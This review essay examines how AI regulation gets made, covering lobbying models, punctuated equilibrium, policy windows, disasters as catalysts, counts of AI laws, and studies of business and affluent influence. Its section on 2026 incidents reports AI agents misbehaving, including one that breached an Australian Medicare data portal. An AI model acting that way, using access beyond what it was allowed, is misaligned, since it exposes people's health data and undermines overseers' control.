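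In the model, the industry can also influence Congress by offering it contributions. If Congress cares only about policy, it sets the default at its own ideal point of 4. If it gives equal weight to policy and contributions, it sets the default at 2, and if it cares only about contributions, at 0.

Other theorists in the review found reasons for a legislature to accept some bias in an agency. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed that an agency may have to move its aims closer to an industry's to get information from that industry. Crawford and Sobel's logic explains why, because a company tells more to an official whose aims are close to its own. A legislature that insists on an independent AI agency should therefore expect companies to tell the agency less, and will need to pay for testing and expert staff to make up for the lost information.

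### What a model can establish

A formal model can prove that something is possible under stated conditions. Hall and Deardorff's model shows how lobbyists who visit only their friends could change policy without changing anyone's mind, so such visits need not waste their clients' money. Laffont and Tirole's model shows how an agency could be captured without ever breaking a rule in public. Models also specify how influence works, which helps reformers decide where to intervene. For example, a ban on campaign contributions might do much to reduce the exchange of contributions for political favors, but it would not affect the subsidy lobbyists provide through free research and drafting.

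How often these things happen and how large the effects are depend on numbers that the modeller has to assume. Nobody has measured, for example, how much value an official gets from each dollar a company spends on favours. If it were a tenth of a cent instead of ten cents, the reasoning would still hold, but the problem would hardly matter. Small changes in a model's set-up can also reverse its conclusion. An agenda setter can get whatever she wants if there is a deadline, but often can't if renegotiation is endless. In McKelvey's model, majority votes can lead to any policy, while in Krehbiel's model of Congress, policy mostly stays the same because he allowed one dimension instead of several and required more than a simple majority.

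Both proofs are correct, so we can tell which one better describes a Congress considering an AI bill only by looking at how often laws change, by how much, and under what conditions.

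## Long-run records of political attention and law-making

Researchers have spent decades sorting hearings, laws, budgets and news stories by subject, so anyone can look up when a government paid attention to a problem and whether policy then changed. Baumgartner and Jones, the political scientists who built the best-known American collection, use it to follow issues over about fifty years. These records can't show what would have happened without a particular accident or election. But they do show how often policy changes and by how much, and the formal models give conflicting results on this.

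### Long calm and sudden change

The main finding is that a policy usually stays nearly the same for years and then changes a great deal at once. In 1993 Baumgartner and Jones named this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from palaeontology. Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, cite German citizenship law as an example. A 1913 statute lasted nearly 87 years, through the Weimar Republic, the Third Reich and the post-war republic in Bonn. Parliament made only small adjustments until 1999, when it opened citizenship to children born and raised in Germany, whatever their parents' descent.

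The explanation starts from the fact that a government's leaders can attend to only a few problems at once, while its committees and agencies can work on many. Most issues therefore stay with a small group of officials, legislators and interest groups, called a policy monopoly, who share a view of the issue and make only small changes. If national attention turns to the issue, newcomers with a different view get involved and may move the decision to another committee, agency or court. American nuclear power is an example. In the 1950s, a federal commission, a joint committee of Congress and the industry ran it with little interference. Critics then took their objections to other committees, the courts and the states, news coverage turned hostile, and utilities stopped ordering reactors. Most of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

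Scarce attention can produce this pattern even when a problem grows steadily. Suppose a problem gets worse by one unit a year, but leaders look at it only when policy has fallen ten units behind. Policy will stay the same for nine years and then change by ten units.

Budgets offer a way to test this, because governments set them in numbers every year. If governments responded to each piece of news in proportion, yearly changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that results when many small, independent influences add up. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared budgets in many Western democracies with that curve and found more tiny changes and more huge ones than it predicts. The pattern held in presidential and parliamentary systems and at every level of government, though it was weaker in local budgets. In most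 systems, it was stronger for increases than for cuts.

The departure from the bell curve is large. In a series of 204 changes in US federal spending, the largest was about 30 times the median. In 204 draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the largest would usually be four or five times the median. In *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, Epp and Baumgartner removed quirks in the federal data that might have created the pattern, but this made little difference.

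The "general law" in the 2009 paper's title is less certain. Jones and his co-authors argued that budget changes follow a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, reanalysed the US series and could not rule out a power function, but two other heavy-tailed curves fitted about equally well. The series has too few very large changes to show which curve is right. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe how researchers also disagree about how to measure the pattern.

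The shape of the distribution also doesn't prove that attention is the cause. A mixture of quiet years and wars would produce many small changes and a few enormous ones, and so would Krehbiel's model, in which policy stays still until an election moves one of the pivots. Better evidence comes from a 2003 study of 15 American data series, including stock prices, elections, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. As Beyer and colleagues report, all 15 were punctuated, and the jumps were more severe where collective action was harder. A committee can hold a hearing with little effort, while a law needs the agreement of hundreds of people. This supports the idea that institutions hold back change, but it fits the pivot model nearly as well as it fits scarce attention.

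The record is evidence against assuming that anyone will keep an AI rule up to date. A compute threshold written into a statute would probably stay the same for years and then change a lot at once. Statutes may be even more static than budgets, because a legislature must pass a budget every year but can leave a statute alone indefinitely. The theory is little help in predicting when such a change would come, and Beyer and colleagues concede that it remains vague about what makes national attention shift.

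### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon wanted to know why officials take some proposals seriously and ignore others. Between 1976 and 1979 he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who dealt with health and transport, and he added 23 case studies, according to SuperSummary's guide to his 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He concluded that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of one another, in what he called streams.

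In the problem stream, attention jumps from one problem to another. In the policy stream, specialists spend years revising proposals and getting colleagues used to them, often before there is any problem to attach them to. The politics stream includes the national mood, interest-group pressure and changes of government, which determine whether anyone in power wants to act. A large change becomes possible when the streams meet during a brief policy window. Kingdon compared advocates of proposals to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they can prepare for a window but can't create one at will. Most windows close unused, since attention often moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016).

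Critics think the scheme is too easy to apply. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (this Jones is Michael, not Bryan), observe that a researcher can read one book and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis. An earlier review of 311 applications had found that most used Kingdon's ideas only superficially. Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, mostly from a list that a leading scholar of the approach had picked, and found few that were theoretically sophisticated. The scheme also gives little guidance on whether a bill will pass, because one can always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician after a law passes, or something that was missing after a bill fails.

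Kingdon's account makes one claim that can be checked against the historical record, that a proposal must be ready before its issue gets political attention. Baumgartner and Jones allow that even a radical, unfamiliar policy can pass quickly if the decision moves to people with no commitment to the existing policy. Advocates of AI rules who accept Kingdon's view should be drafting bills now and getting specialists used to them. Those who accept Baumgartner and Jones's view might do better to look for a more receptive committee or agency.

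### Bills that never reach a vote

Political attention and a finished draft don't help a bill if the chamber's leaders keep it off the floor. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins measured how often this power fails, using final passage votes in the US House of Representatives since 1877. They counted a party as "rolled" when most of its members voted against a bill that passed anyway. They reported that the majority party was rolled on only a few percent of these votes, compared with roughly a quarter for the minority party.

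They took the gap as evidence that the majority party's leaders control the floor. Krehbiel objected that the gap might appear even if leaders had no such power, because the median member of the House normally belongs to the majority party.

The scale of strictness from 0 to 10 can illustrate his objection. Suppose the median member of the House is at 5, the majority party's median is at 6 and the minority's is at 2. Existing policies are spread evenly along the scale, and the House moves each of them to 5. The majority party's median member prefers existing policies between 5 and 7 to the change, so the majority is rolled on about 20 percent of the votes. The minority's median member prefers those between 0 and 5, so the minority is rolled on about 50 percent. The parties are rolled at very different rates even though nobody controls the agenda.

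But the majority's figure in this example is 20 percent without blocking, and it would fall to zero if the leaders could block bills. The real figure is a few percent, low enough that some blocking seems likely. How much depends on where existing policies lie, which nobody can observe directly. The finding also concerns only the power to block bills, and doesn't show that leaders can pass whatever they want.

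### Disasters and the laws that follow them

A sudden disaster, or focusing event, is the best-known way for a neglected problem to get attention. *After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares how Congress and the press responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It covers whole classes of disaster, including those that led to no law, which makes it more informative than a list of famous reforms.

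Birkland found that the effect depended heavily on who was there to use the event. Seismologists and engineers used each large earthquake to press for research and safer buildings, and Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977. Hurricanes did as much damage or more, but no comparable group pressed for prevention, and Congress mostly discussed relief money. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within about 17 months of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska, ending an argument over liability that had lasted since the 1970s. Three Mile Island led to many hearings but little legislation, because organised groups for and against nuclear power were already deadlocked.

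The oil spill fits Kingdon's claim that the proposal must come first, but American drug law fits it only in part. In the autumn of 1937, more than 100 people, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety, which the law did not require. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined the episode in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007).

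Reformers had introduced the first version of the bill in 1933, and successive drafts had stalled for more than four years. The most important provision, which required companies to submit evidence of safety to the government before selling a new drug, entered the legislation after the deaths. The stalled bill gave Congress something to amend, and officials and women's organisations had already campaigned for it. So having a draft ready probably helps, but a disaster can also lead to a much stronger rule than the draft contained. One case can't show whether Congress would have acted without an existing bill.

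### The AI incidents of 2026

AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in 2026 that might qualify as focusing events. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of these agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

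The breach drew attention at the top of Australian politics, but it lacked several features that Birkland associated with focusing events. He expected the public and policymakers to learn of such an event at about the same time, but a company disclosed this one months after it happened. He also expected visible harm to an identifiable place or group, and there were no injured patients to testify. In November the Australian government was still planning its response, and by early December neither Australia nor the United States appeared to have passed a statute in response to the disclosures. It is too soon to call the disclosures failures, since the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. American states have also had little chance to act, because most had finished their 2026 sessions by July.

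Deaths linked to companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, look much more like focusing events. In August 2025 a widely reported teenage suicide brought closer scrutiny from lawmakers and regulators, and California enacted rules for companion chatbots that October. Some legislative work had begun before August, as a senator had introduced the California bill in January and Utah had regulated mental health chatbots in March. Earlier deaths had also prompted lawsuits. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 companion-chatbot or similar laws, from more than 100 bills, and most built on the laws that California and New York had passed the year before. There were victims, parents who campaigned, and existing laws to copy. The Medicare breach had none of these, though a more harmful failure by an AI agent might.

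### Who moves attention to AI

Congress's attention to AI jumped well before these events. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and 102 in 2025. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts such a jump in activities that are easy to undertake, such as holding hearings. Federal law has not made a similar jump.

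Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the public influences how much attention Congress pays to AI. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019, and compared them week by week. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical swing, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, an increase of 22 percent. When Congress's tweeting rose by an equivalent amount, public tweeting rose by only 2 percent. A second analysis, of effects over the following weeks, also suggested that the public influenced Congress.

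The link was clear only when people tweeted about AI's economic promise, in which case Congress's tweets on that theme rose by 20 percent. The estimates for ethics (13 percent) and competition with other countries (4 percent) were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI. However, members posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, too few to rule out a real effect.

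Schiff is cautious about causation, since the same event could have prompted both the public and legislators to tweet. People who use #AI are also not typical of the public, and a tweet does not commit a legislator to act. An earlier study of 100 policy topics, which Schiff cites, found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. At state level, CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) uses 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 on all kinds of issues. It found that state legislators followed members of Congress and politically engaged partisans in their own states, but did not much follow presidents or the national media. An organised minority of voters may therefore have more effect on a state's agenda than a national publicity campaign.

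More attention need not mean more support for regulation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent. They used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify the 5,317 speeches about AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55 percent were investment or help with adoption, 22 percent regulation or restriction, 21 percent training and 2 percent compensation for workers.

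Parties differed more in what they thought AI would do than in how much they talked about it. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work, while 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology. The study covers only debates about work, in parliaments with usable records, so parties might divide differently over catastrophic risk. But a campaign that gets ministers to talk about AI may well lead to subsidies instead of safety rules.

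### Counting AI laws

Members of Congress introduce many AI bills and pass few. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, they introduced 181 in 2023, up from 88 the year before. Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related laws passed by Congress from 2016 to 2025, more than in any other G20 country. One of them, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. None of the 25 set up a comprehensive federal framework for AI.

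The states have been much more active. In *2025 State of State AI Policy*, the tracking service MultiState.ai counted 634 bills introduced in 2024, of which 99 were enacted, and 1,208 introduced in 2025, of which 144 were enacted. The number of laws rose by almost half, but the share of bills that became law fell from 16 to 12 percent. Growth paused in the first half of 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) reports 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29, though ten of the states that had not yet passed any were still in session.

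Most of these laws have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Of the 144 enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to public bodies and 27 imposed no duties, such as those setting up study groups. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Among them were California's and New York's laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), which required developers to publish or report on their safety practices. In the first half of 2026, states concentrated on companion chatbots, consumer protection and data centres. Brennen counts the 28 data-centre laws separately from the rest. By July, Illinois was the only other state close to enacting a frontier safety law, though Connecticut had adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

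Federal pressure may have influenced that choice of subjects. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order exempted child safety and data-centre infrastructure, and states then legislated heavily on both. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have weakened the order's deterrent effect, but notes that both subjects would probably have drawn attention anyway.

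The number of state AI laws depends on how they are defined. For 2025, MultiState.ai counts 144, Stanford 150 and Brennen 159. Stanford includes a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it can miss a law on automated decisions that uses other words. In its national figures, Stanford counts a large statute with many AI provisions once, the same as a minor one.

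A higher count of AI laws doesn't necessarily mean stricter regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits the government's power to restrict computing, counts as an AI law. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act counts too, although legislators removed most of its duties on private companies before passing it. Colorado narrowed its broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 by passing another law, so the count can rise while the rules get weaker.

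Counts of enacted laws miss some of the most important decisions. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill, which kept every existing state law in force but added nothing to the count. More than 1,000 of the state bills introduced in 2025 did not become law that year. A majority may have opposed some of them, and a committee chair may have declined to schedule others, but the count is the same in either case.

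## Statistical studies of whose preferences become policy

Counts of hearings and laws don't show whose wishes a government followed, so researchers record what companies, campaigners or voters wanted on many issues, then calculate whose wishes best predicted what the government did. The two best-known American studies seem to conflict. One found that the richer side in a lobbying fight wins about as often as the poorer side. The other found that affluent people and organised interests shape policy while average citizens have almost no effect on it.

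### A random sample of lobbying

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted a sample of lobbying campaigns that included failures, which most accounts miss because they start from a famous victory. No list of everything lobbyists work on exists, so they drew organisations at random from the reports that US law requires lobbying organisations to file, giving the most active the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist on the staff of each one which federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers in nursing homes.

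A side meant everyone who wanted the same result, whether or not they worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides, of which 130 wanted a change and 84 defended the status quo. Sixty issues had two sides and 16 had one. About 40 percent of the 2,221 major participants were government officials who were pressing for an outcome themselves.

The team followed each issue for about four years and recorded whether each side had achieved none, some or all of its aims. Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and had still not changed on 58 (about 60 percent) after four. By then, 13 issues had seen a modest change and 27 a significant one, so most changes were large. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of sulphur in petrol, where the permitted level had changed little for years before the Environmental Protection Agency cut it by 90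 percent.

The status quo has several advantages. Attention is scarce, so many proposals fail without anyone opposing them. In fights that have lasted for years, both sides already know the arguments, so a new slogan changes few minds. Defenders can also point out that the results of a change are uncertain, and officials tend to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that a side's resources predicted very little about whether its lobbying succeeded. They added up each side's campaign contributions, lobbying spending, staff, assets and other resources. The correlation between a side's resources and its success was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner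 2008), a set of lecture slides, compares the sides issue by issue. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50 percent. The side with more high-level allies in government won 78 percent of the time, though only 23 issues allowed that comparison.

One reason is that rich organisations often lobby against each other. An earlier paper by the team, *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), found that businesses had far more money than citizen groups, but that the two sides of a typical issue were fairly evenly matched. Citizen groups often had a wealthy business or professional association on their side. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so if each side has both rich and poor members, an organisation's wealth doesn't predict whether it wins.

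Money made some difference. In a statistical model that held other things constant, a side defending the status quo had a 76 percent chance of success if its resource advantage was at the 20th percentile and 94 percent if it was at the 80th. For sides seeking change, the chance rose from 17 to 32 percent, though this benefit had disappeared in a model of results after four years. The president's administration mattered more. Defenders of the status quo succeeded 88 percent of the time when the administration was not promoting the change and 29 percent when it was. These models treat a side's government allies as separate from its money, so they understate the effect of money if it helps to win allies.

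### Power already in the status quo

Baumgartner gives another reason why these results don't prove that the rich lack influence. A powerful industry has probably won much of what it wanted in earlier fights, so existing policy reflects its power. Later lobbying concerns changes to that policy.

Suppose an even contest between an industry and its critics would produce a rule that scores 5 on a scale of strictness, but the industry's greater power long ago produced one that scores 2. If neither side's power changes, the rule will stay near 2, with only small random movements. A researcher who studies the years when power is stable will find no link between the industry's money and changes in the rule, even though the industry's power is why the rule is at 2.

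This argument fits advanced AI less well. Where a new technology has no specific rules, companies have the advantage of defending the status quo without having had to win an earlier fight for it. If a state passes a law first, they lose that advantage, because those that want the law repealed have to campaign for a change.

The sample also contains only issues that somebody lobbied on. When pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, crime ranked first, but only five of the 98 issues concerned crime or family policy, while 21 concerned health. Corporations, trade associations and professional bodies supplied 74 percent of the issues, and citizen groups 15 percent. The everyday worries of poor and unemployed people hardly appeared. Baumgartner considers this absence a more serious problem for democracy than the outcomes of lobbying fights, and no study of those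 fights can measure it.

The team interviewed people who lobbied Congress, so lawsuits and small regulatory questions are probably under-represented too. It left out lobbyists for hire, who might have refused to discuss their clients. The Cato Institute's reviewer suggests that powerful groups may do better in agencies, where there may be no opposing side. The study provides little evidence about agencies or standards bodies, where much of an AI law would take shape.

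### Average citizens and the affluent

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also coded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the government made each change within four years.

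Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy when tested separately. When they put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. By their estimate, a policy change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it, and about a 45 percent chance if four in five did. Support among average citizens made almost no difference. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and several newspapers reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

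People at the 90th percentile of income are not very rich. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) puts that percentile at a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, would earn together. The data contain no direct evidence about billionaires.

Affluent and average people also want mostly the same things. Their levels of support for the 1,779 proposals have a correlation of 0.94. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien therefore counted only the 185 proposals, about a tenth of the total, on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 98 (53 percent) and average people on 87 (47 percent), a gap small enough for chance to explain.

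The count also shows how much easier it is to block a policy than to pass one. The group opposing a change won in 125 of the 185 cases. The affluent got 40 of the 107 changes that only they wanted (37 percent), and the middle got 20 of 78 (26 percent). With so few cases, this difference too could be chance.

Gilens (2015) argues in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that counting how often people get the policies they want doesn't measure their influence. He grants that ordinary citizens often win, but as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". He also found that affluent people were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replies in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result rests on 5.1 percent of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would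 have been different. Enns's calculation shows that the practical stakes were small on the issues in the data, but it doesn't show whose preferences caused the outcomes.

### Can the data separate the groups?

Showing who has influence requires a statistical model, and critics doubt that Gilens and Page's model can do it. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence and reported that Gilens and Page's method would still estimate that influence at close to zero more than 20 percent of the time. Gilens replied in 2016 that Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of his simulated datasets, and that his selection favoured those in which citizens appeared weak. With all the datasets kept and a second error corrected, the method went wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Gilens was also right that correlated predictors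 make estimates less precise without biasing them.

This reply does not refute Bashir's other points. The model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement count as nine separate victories for the affluent, although Congress made one decision. When four in five average citizens favoured a change, it happened 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when four in five affluent people favoured it.

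Gilens had also used a second method, which kept only proposals on which support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. Enns (2026) found a flaw in this method, an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Proposal | Affluent in favour | Poor in favour | Chance of passing |
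|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 30% |

Of four hypothetical proposals, the affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the affluent do. From A to B, and again from C to D, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of passing rises by 10 points. But a single line fitted through all four proposals shows no relation between the support of the poor and the chance of passing. For the affluent, the fitted chance of passing rises by 16 points for every 40 points of support, more than the 10-point rise within each pair. A researcher would conclude that only the affluent influence policy.

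The real data show the same pattern. Using Gilens's method, Enns reproduced estimates of 0.02 for the poorest group and 0.46 for the affluent. When he controlled for which group liked each proposal more, the estimates became 0.33 and 0.31. But the corrected method also gave the poor apparent influence in a simulation where only the affluent counted, because the two groups agree so often, so the new estimates do not prove that governments listen to the poor. The estimates in Gilens and Page's own model depend heavily on how much of that agreement is attributed to survey error, and nobody knows the true figure. Enns concludes that these data cannot show which income group policy follows.

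Proposals like A and B, which the affluent like more, still have a better chance of passing than proposals like C and D. In an exchange with Enns, the statistician Gelman suggested that this is close to what most people had taken Gilens to mean (*Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, 2026). Enns is not sure that the better chance helps the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of them supported a cut to Medicare, compared with 6 percent of the poor, and a better chance of passage did not help the other 83 percent of the affluent. The claim that average citizens have no influence has lost its support, but unequal influence remains possible.

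The finding about interest groups is more reliable, because business groups' positions are almost unrelated to public opinion (the correlation is -0.07), which makes their effects easy to separate. When Enns treated the public as a single group, both public opinion and business groups' positions clearly predicted policy. On a common scale, the estimates were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, a difference that could be due to chance. Polls showing support for AI rules are therefore of some use in predicting what will pass, but so are the positions of business groups.

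Researchers have repeated Gilens's work in Europe, where campaigns cost less and unions are often stronger. Schakel (2019), in *Unequal policy responsiveness in the Netherlands*, examined 291 proposed changes between 1979 and 2012 and found a bias towards the rich in a country where one would least expect it. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2021) combined data from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and found that policy in all four countries matched the wishes of affluent citizens much better than those of everyone else. These studies followed Gilens's approach, so they are also open to Enns's objection. A wider comparison across countries, *Rich have a slight edge*, found the small advantage its title describes.

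### What the money buys

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, argues that companies would give far more if contributions could buy contracts. In the 2000 elections, defence firms and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Few political action committees gave a candidate as much as the law allowed.

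"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against what donors wanted. The paper concluded that most giving is a form of political participation, like volunteering, and that most of the money comes from individuals. Its argument covers only campaign contributions, and organised interests spend several times more on lobbying. It also predates super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI companies and investors now fund some of these groups.

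Some studies have found very large returns to lobbying. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) examined a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004 for profits American companies had earned abroad. The law let companies deduct 85 percent of the profits they brought home, which cut the tax rate on those profits from 35 to 5.25 percent. The firms that had lobbied for the law saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying.

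That figure is the return if lobbying produced the entire saving. If the campaign raised the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, the expected return was $22 per dollar spent, and if it raised the chance by one point, the return was $2.20. Companies that had not lobbied could also use the holiday. Alexander and her colleagues also chose a campaign that succeeded. A fair average would include companies that spent money lobbying for tax breaks Congress never passed.

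Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) examines the energy industry's lobbying over federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008, including lobbying that failed. It uses a formal model to estimate how spending on each side changed a policy's chance of enactment. Spending changed that chance only very slightly, but the estimated average return was still over 130 percent, or about $2.30 in expected value for each dollar spent. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how firms decide what to spend.

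This explains how lobbying can be profitable without appearing to work. Suppose a clause in an AI bill is worth $500 million to a company. At Kang's average return, $1 million of lobbying produces $2.3 million in expected value, so it needs to raise the company's chance of getting the clause by less than half a percentage point. To detect a rise from, say, 30 to 30.5 percent, a researcher would need more than 100,000 bills in each comparison group. Baumgartner and his colleagues had 98 issues, so their study could have missed an effect large enough to make the lobbying profitable.

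*Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012), examines what clients pay for by following lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell immediately by 24 percent, or roughly $180,000 a year, and stayed lower. The fall was larger when the senator had been more powerful. The lobbyists still knew as much about subjects such as health care or banking, so the lost revenue must have come from the connection. However, they kept about three-quarters of their revenue, and the study doesn't show how the connection affected policy, only what clients would pay for it.

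*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) compared lobbyists' connections with their expertise. When members of Congress moved to committees dealing with new subjects, the lobbyists connected to them tended to start lobbying on those subjects too. Someone who sold only expertise would have stayed with the old subject. The study also found a smaller group of specialists who had contact with politicians of both parties, as one would expect of experts. Clients paid extra for connections more consistently than for expertise. This fits both the idea that lobbyists sell access and Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy to allies.

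### When business wins in the European Union

The US studies might reflect a political system with unusually many ways to block a bill, so evidence from the EU is a useful check. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) used text analysis to compare what interest groups wrote in public consultations with how the European Commission's policy changed afterwards. It covered 56 proposals and about 2,700 groups. A group's own wealth did little to predict whether the policy moved its way. The combined information, economic weight and public support of everyone on its side predicted it much better. As in Washington, an organisation does well when it has the right allies, but in Brussels a coalition's economic weight also seemed to matter.

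In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall studied the positions of more than 1,000 organisations on 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business was less successful on average than citizen groups. Companies were mostly defending the status quo, while the Commission and the European Parliament often wanted stricter rules. Business did better on issues that caused little conflict.

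This looks like the reverse of the American result, since here the defenders of the status quo lost. The samples explain much of the difference. Baumgartner's team included ideas that lobbyists worked on but that never went any further. Every case in the European study was already a formal Commission proposal, and most of those eventually become law. By that stage, companies can only try to soften the text. The advantage of the status quo is therefore greatest before a government has committed itself to acting. It also depends on who controls the agenda, because an administration or Commission that wants a rule can overcome much of that advantage.

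### Quiet politics

In both Washington and Brussels, business does best when no one opposes it. Four political scientists, three of them from Baumgartner's team, reexamined the 98 American issues and reported their results in Good Authority, an online publication. Business and citizen groups succeeded equally often when they faced opposition. Business groups without opponents often got what they wanted, such as money for Army helicopters, while officials mostly ignored citizen groups without opponents.

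Most issues get little scrutiny. Twelve of the 98 had no newspaper coverage, and half of the rest had 15 or fewer stories in 29 major newspapers during the study. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which gave the result a name, examined the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Most voters neither knew nor cared about these rules, and managers generally got the ones they wanted. Politicians had little to gain by learning a dull subject, so they deferred to managers' expertise and often left the drafting to working groups that managers dominated. When the public does pay attention, as it sometimes does to executives' pay, expertise counts for less and politicians have a reason to oppose business.

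A single AI bill can contain both kinds of politics. Newspapers, unions and rival companies will notice a proposal to license AI developers. Perhaps only a few companies will study how the bill defines a developer, or whether a firm may withhold its test results as trade secrets. Lobbying on such clauses is more likely to succeed because fewer people will oppose it, and one definition can determine whether the licence requirement applies to anyone.

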